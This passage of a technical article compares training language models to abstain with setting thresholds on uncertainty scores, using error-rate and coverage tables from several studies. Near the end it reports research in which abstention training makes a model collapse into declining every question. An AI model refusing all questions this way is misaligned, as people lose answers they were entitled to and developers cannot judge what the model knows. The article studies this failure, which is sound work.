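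| Share of wrong answers that the second model also gives | Error rate after the check, Opus 5.5 | Error rate after the check, Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 9.6% | 3.1% | 0.9% |
| 25% | 7.7% | 2.4% |
| 50% | 14.2% | 4.7% |

The check brings Opus 5.5 within a 5% error target only if the second model repeats at most about 16% of its wrong answers. For Carbon, the second model can repeat just over half. In both cases the check also discards a fifth of the right answers, and Carbon's coverage falls from 63% to less than 50%.

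The 9.6% comes from two models by different developers, and other pairs might share more errors. The published AA-Omniscience figures can't settle this because they give totals for each model and don't show which questions it got wrong. Two models with 17 wrong answers per hundred questions could make all the same mistakes or have none in common. A developer therefore has to measure how often both models give the same wrong answer on labelled questions. If their wrong answers differ, the system abstains because the models disagree.

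## Training a model to abstain, compared with setting a threshold

Training can teach a model to decline questions on its own, as the leading commercial models do. This may reduce errors among the answers it still gives, but setting a threshold on the score of a model without such training can also do that. A fair comparison requires measuring how many errors each method leaves when both answer the same number of questions.

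### One trained model, one point on the curve

TruthRL, a typical training method, samples several responses to each question. It assigns a reward of 1 to a correct answer, −1 to a wrong answer, and a value in between to "I don't know." The trained model answers a certain share of questions, which gives a single point on the risk–coverage plot. Changing the threshold on one model's uncertainty score gives a whole curve.

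Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* that retraining a model with a different abstention reward gives little control over its coverage, the share of questions it answers. They trained three models on three question sets with abstention rewards of −0.5, 0 and 0.5. In eight of the nine combinations of model and question set, coverage varied by less than 5 percentage points across the three rewards. In separate runs, coverage stayed near 100% when the reward for abstaining was −1, the same as for an error. Raising the reward to −0.9 cut coverage abruptly, and raising it further changed little.

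A likely cause of the sudden drop that Zhang and colleagues saw is the training algorithm, group relative policy optimization, which subtracts the average reward of the responses to a question and then divides by their standard deviation. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) shows that the division removes the effect of a penalty's size whenever a group of responses contains only two kinds of outcome. Suppose two of four responses are wrong and two are abstentions. After the division, the abstentions count as +1 and the errors as −1, whether the abstention reward is 0.5 or −0.9. If the abstention reward falls to −1, the same reward as an error, all four responses count as zero.

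### Error rates at matched coverage

Suppose one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has a lower error rate, but the second might do equally well if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. Zhang and colleagues therefore count the answers given by the model trained to abstain, accept the same number of the comparison model's least uncertain answers, and compare the error rates.

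The experiments used Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on Natural Questions, TriviaQA and PopQA, whose questions cover both famous and obscure subjects. Besides TruthRL, they included R-Tuning, which fine-tunes a model on examples labelled "sure" or "unsure", and UCPO, which adjusts the abstention reward during training. The table gives error rates averaged over the nine combinations of model and dataset. Coverage differs between rows, so error rates can be compared fairly only within a row.

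| Abstention training method | Error rate of the trained model | Original model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, semantic entropy | Accuracy-trained model, correctness probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R-Tuning | 29.0% | 23.6% | 22.8% | 20.9% |
| TruthRL (abstention reward 0) | 26.9% | 31.3% | 27.4% | 26.0% |
| UCPO | 32.0% | 24.6% | 25.5% | 22.6% |

Only TruthRL beat a threshold on the original model's semantic entropy, and it did so because its answers were more accurate. Out of every 1,000 TriviaQA questions, the original Qwen2.5-7B got about 398 wrong. TruthRL answered 727 and declined 273. A semantic entropy threshold with the same coverage withheld 237 of the original model's wrong answers, leaving 161 errors, or 22.1% of the questions answered. TruthRL declined almost the same number of the questions that the original model got wrong, 235, but it also changed 45 more answers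 from wrong to right than from right to wrong. That left 118 errors, or 16.2%.

If the gain comes from better answers, a developer could train for accuracy alone and set a threshold afterwards. The last two columns of the table show this approach, which Zhang and colleagues call TAPS. With a probe as the score, TAPS had a lower error rate than TruthRL in 17 of 27 comparisons, and its error rate was 1.5 points lower on average across all 27. Accuracy training lowers the ratio required by the earlier inequality, and the developer can still adjust the threshold.

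### What happens at low coverage

Accuracy training lowered the error rate in 81 of 90 comparisons with the original model. All nine exceptions used semantic entropy, and the largest increases in error were at low coverage, the end of the curve that a strict target depends on. The table shows error rates for Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions.

| Coverage | Semantic entropy, original | Semantic entropy, accuracy-trained | Probe, original | Probe, accuracy-trained |
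|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50.6% | 46.3% | 43.3% | 47.1% | 38.6% |
| 32.5% | 34.5% | 40.6% | 38.7% | 31.1% |
| 14.7% | 19.8% | 36.9% | 28.2% | 23.8% |

With semantic entropy, the accuracy-trained model's error rate barely falls as it answers fewer questions, probably because training made the model repeat more of its wrong answers. The researchers refitted the probe after training, and its error rates fell at every coverage level.

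Zhang and colleagues set no error target, but some of their results are below 5%. On TriviaQA, the original Qwen3-8B had an error rate of 3.2% at 46% coverage with semantic entropy as the score, although it got about a third of all the questions wrong. Accuracy training reduced this error rate to 2.1%. UCPO's error rate at the same coverage was 11.2%. The true error rates are probably lower, because the language model that graded the answers was strict. In a check of 300 answers against human labels, it disagreed with the labels on 27, and 25 of those were correct answers that it had not marked correct.

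Another experiment favours abstention training. When the researchers applied a probe to the answers of a TruthRL-trained Qwen3-8B, the resulting curve largely overlapped the TAPS curve on TriviaQA and was sometimes better at low coverage on the other two question sets. The probe can only remove answers, because the trained model gives no answer to the questions it declines.

### A trained policy and a trained score

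Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, compared both kinds of training on one model, Qwen3-14B. Their reward depends on a required confidence τ: a right answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong answer loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. Utility is the average reward per question, which works out as

coverage × (1 − error rate − τ).

It is positive only if the accuracy of the accepted answers exceeds τ. A system that never answers scores zero.

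For the trained policy, they stated τ in the prompt and used reinforcement learning on 504 questions, in four variants with three runs each. For the trained score, they left the answering model unchanged and trained a small add-on network to predict whether a proposed answer was right, using 8,000 labelled answers to 2,000 questions. They used another 500 questions to convert the network's output into a probability. The system answers if that probability exceeds τ. The comparison score was the original model's probability that its answer is true, converted in the same way.

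The trained score raised the AUROC on TriviaQA from 0.78 to 0.85. With τ at 0.65, it accepted 41% of 2,000 test questions with an error rate of 16.2%, while the original score accepted 40% with an error rate of 23.0%. Since coverage is almost equal, the lower error rate shows that the trained score ranks the answers better. The next table covers stricter settings, which the researchers tested on only 200 questions. Each cell gives coverage, then error rate. The policy in the table is the variant with the highest utility in the main test.

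| τ | Original score | Trained score | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 41.0% / 23.2% | 42.3% / 14.2% | 30.8% / 26.5% |
| 0.75 | 23.5% / 17.0% | 33.5% / 10.9% | 30.3% / 27.5% |
| 0.85 | 0.5% / 0% | 18.8% / 7.1% | 28.8% / 26.6% |
| 0.90 | no answers | 10.3% / 1.6% | 26.5% / 23.9% |
| 0.95 | no answers | 1.3% / 0% | 24.5% / 24.5% |

The policy's behavior hardly changed with τ, and about a quarter of its answers were wrong even at τ = 0.95. It answered fewer questions than a threshold on the original score allowed at τ = 0.65, yet a larger share of its answers were wrong. However, the training was brief and the results varied widely between runs, so Terven and colleagues draw no conclusion about reinforcement learning in general.

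The trained score reached error rates below 5%, but on very few answers. The 1.6% is one error in 62 answers, pooled over three training runs on the same 200 questions, and the zero at τ = 0.95 is based on eight answers. Neither result is enough to certify a 5% error rate with the Clopper–Pearson bound. On the full 2,000 questions, the error rate at τ = 0.85 was 11.3%, compared with 7.1% on the 200, so the smaller set may understate the error rate. Grading has the opposite effect, because it required an exact match with a reference answer, and a partial review found 21 correct TriviaQA answers marked wrong.

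The improvement transferred poorly to Natural Questions. AUROC rose from 0.65 to 0.79, but at τ = 0.85 a third of the accepted answers were wrong and average utility was negative.

### Training the order of the answers

Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train a model to state higher confidence in its right answers than in its wrong ones. Their method, RLSR, ranks a batch of answers by stated confidence. A right answer gets a larger reward the higher it ranks, and a wrong answer at the same rank gets an equal penalty, so the most confident errors are penalized most.

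Qwen2.5-7B, trained this way on HotpotQA, was about as accurate over all questions as versions trained for accuracy or calibration, but its error rate fell faster as coverage decreased. On two test sets from the same source, 66.0% of the most confident tenth of its answers were right, compared with 53.5% after calibration training and 45.5% after accuracy training. The training changed the curve of error rate against coverage, as Terven and colleagues' trained score also did.

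Training with RLSR did not lower the error rate enough to meet a strict target. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, Luo and colleagues aimed for an error rate of 25%. The RLSR model answered 3% of the questions and got 8 of those 38 answers wrong, an error rate of 21%. The confidence threshold was already at its maximum of 1.0, so this model and score could not reach a 5% target. The researchers note that their training objective covers the whole curve of error rate against coverage and does not guarantee that the model will meet a particular target.

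### Models that follow a stated target

Removing the division by the standard deviation lets a single model learn to follow an accuracy target written in its prompt. He et al. trained Qwen3 models this way. Averaged over eight tests, the 4-billion-parameter model abstained on about 19% of questions when the target was 10% and 49% when it was 90%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 68% to 81%, still below the strictest target of 90%.

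On problems from AIME, a US mathematics competition, the researchers tested targets up to 95%, and accuracy generally met or exceeded the target in the prompt. They don't state the coverage at 95%. They also sampled 1,024 responses per target to problems from only two years of the competition, so the accepted answers may come from a few easy problems. The model met its targets much less well on factual questions. Over all targets, the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell short by an average of 21 points on AA-Omniscience and 37 points on SimpleQA Verified, both tests of factual knowledge.

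When He and colleagues compared this model with one that states its confidence, with an external threshold applied to that confidence, the two risk–coverage curves were close. The main difference was that the target-following model's curve extended to lower coverage.

### A cost per error in place of a target

A developer can also state how bad an error is and let that decide when to answer. Suppose a right answer earns 1, an abstention 0 and an error −λ. An answer with probability q of being right then earns q − λ(1 − q) on average, which is positive exactly when

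q > λ / (1 + λ).

The limit is 50% for λ = 1, 90% for λ = 9, and 95% for λ = 19. This is Chow's rule with a different scale for the penalties. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) proposes stating such a limit in the instructions of every test.

The 95% limit applies to each answer, whereas a 5% target limits the average error rate across answers. In this invented example, the chance of a correct answer is known for three groups of questions.

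| Group | Questions | Chance of being right | Expected right / wrong | Total reward at λ = 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 400 | 99% | 396 / 4 | +320 |
| Medium | 200 | 92% | 184 / 16 | −120 |
| Hard | 400 | 60% | 240 / 160 | −2,800 |

The penalty-based rule answers only the easy questions, for 40% coverage and a 1% error rate. A rule that maximizes coverage under a 5% target also answers all the medium questions and 28 of the hard ones. This raises coverage to 62.8%, but the total reward is only about 4, compared with 0 for answering nothing. If the penalty for an error really should equal the reward for 19 correct answers, a system that just meets a 5% target earns a total reward of zero.

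Penalizing wrong answers does not remove the minimum error rate. Suppose a right answer adds 1 point and a wrong answer subtracts λ = 19. In the 1,000-question example, the 400 right and 40 wrong answers at the lowest uncertainty level total 400 − 760 = −360. The other levels do worse, so the best rule abstains on everything. Answering would give a positive total only if λ were below 10. The alternative score has 300 right answers and 10 wrong ones at its lowest level, for a total of 110 at λ = 19. At this penalty, a threshold gives a positive total exactly when its true error rate is below 5%.

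A penalty for wrong answers treats error rates of 4.9% and 5.1% as nearly equal, and it takes coverage into account. Ravikumar (2026) points out in *The Missing "I Don't Know"* that it also allows a direct comparison of systems that answer different numbers of questions. Ravikumar rescored eight models from 2024 on SimpleQA, and a system that never answers scored higher than all of them with the penalty λ set to 1 or 2. The most accurate model was right on only 47% of the questions it attempted. The drawback, as with Chow's rule, is that someone has to choose the penalty. Ravikumar suggests publishing results for a range of values.

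Telling a model to abstain below a threshold does not ensure that it will. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of small open models with a stated threshold of 75%, and all of them scored worse than they would have by always abstaining. The wording of the prompt affected abstention much more than the threshold did. Adding a line that told the models to reply only with an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

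Training on the rule can fail in the opposite direction. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient and the KL Anchor*, show that a model can collapse into declining every question. As its probability of answering approaches zero, the training signal that could make it answer again and the usual penalty for drifting away from the original model both fade. The developer then can't tell from the model's refusals whether any answer would have been worth giving. With an outside threshold, the model still answers every question, so the developer can grade the answers.
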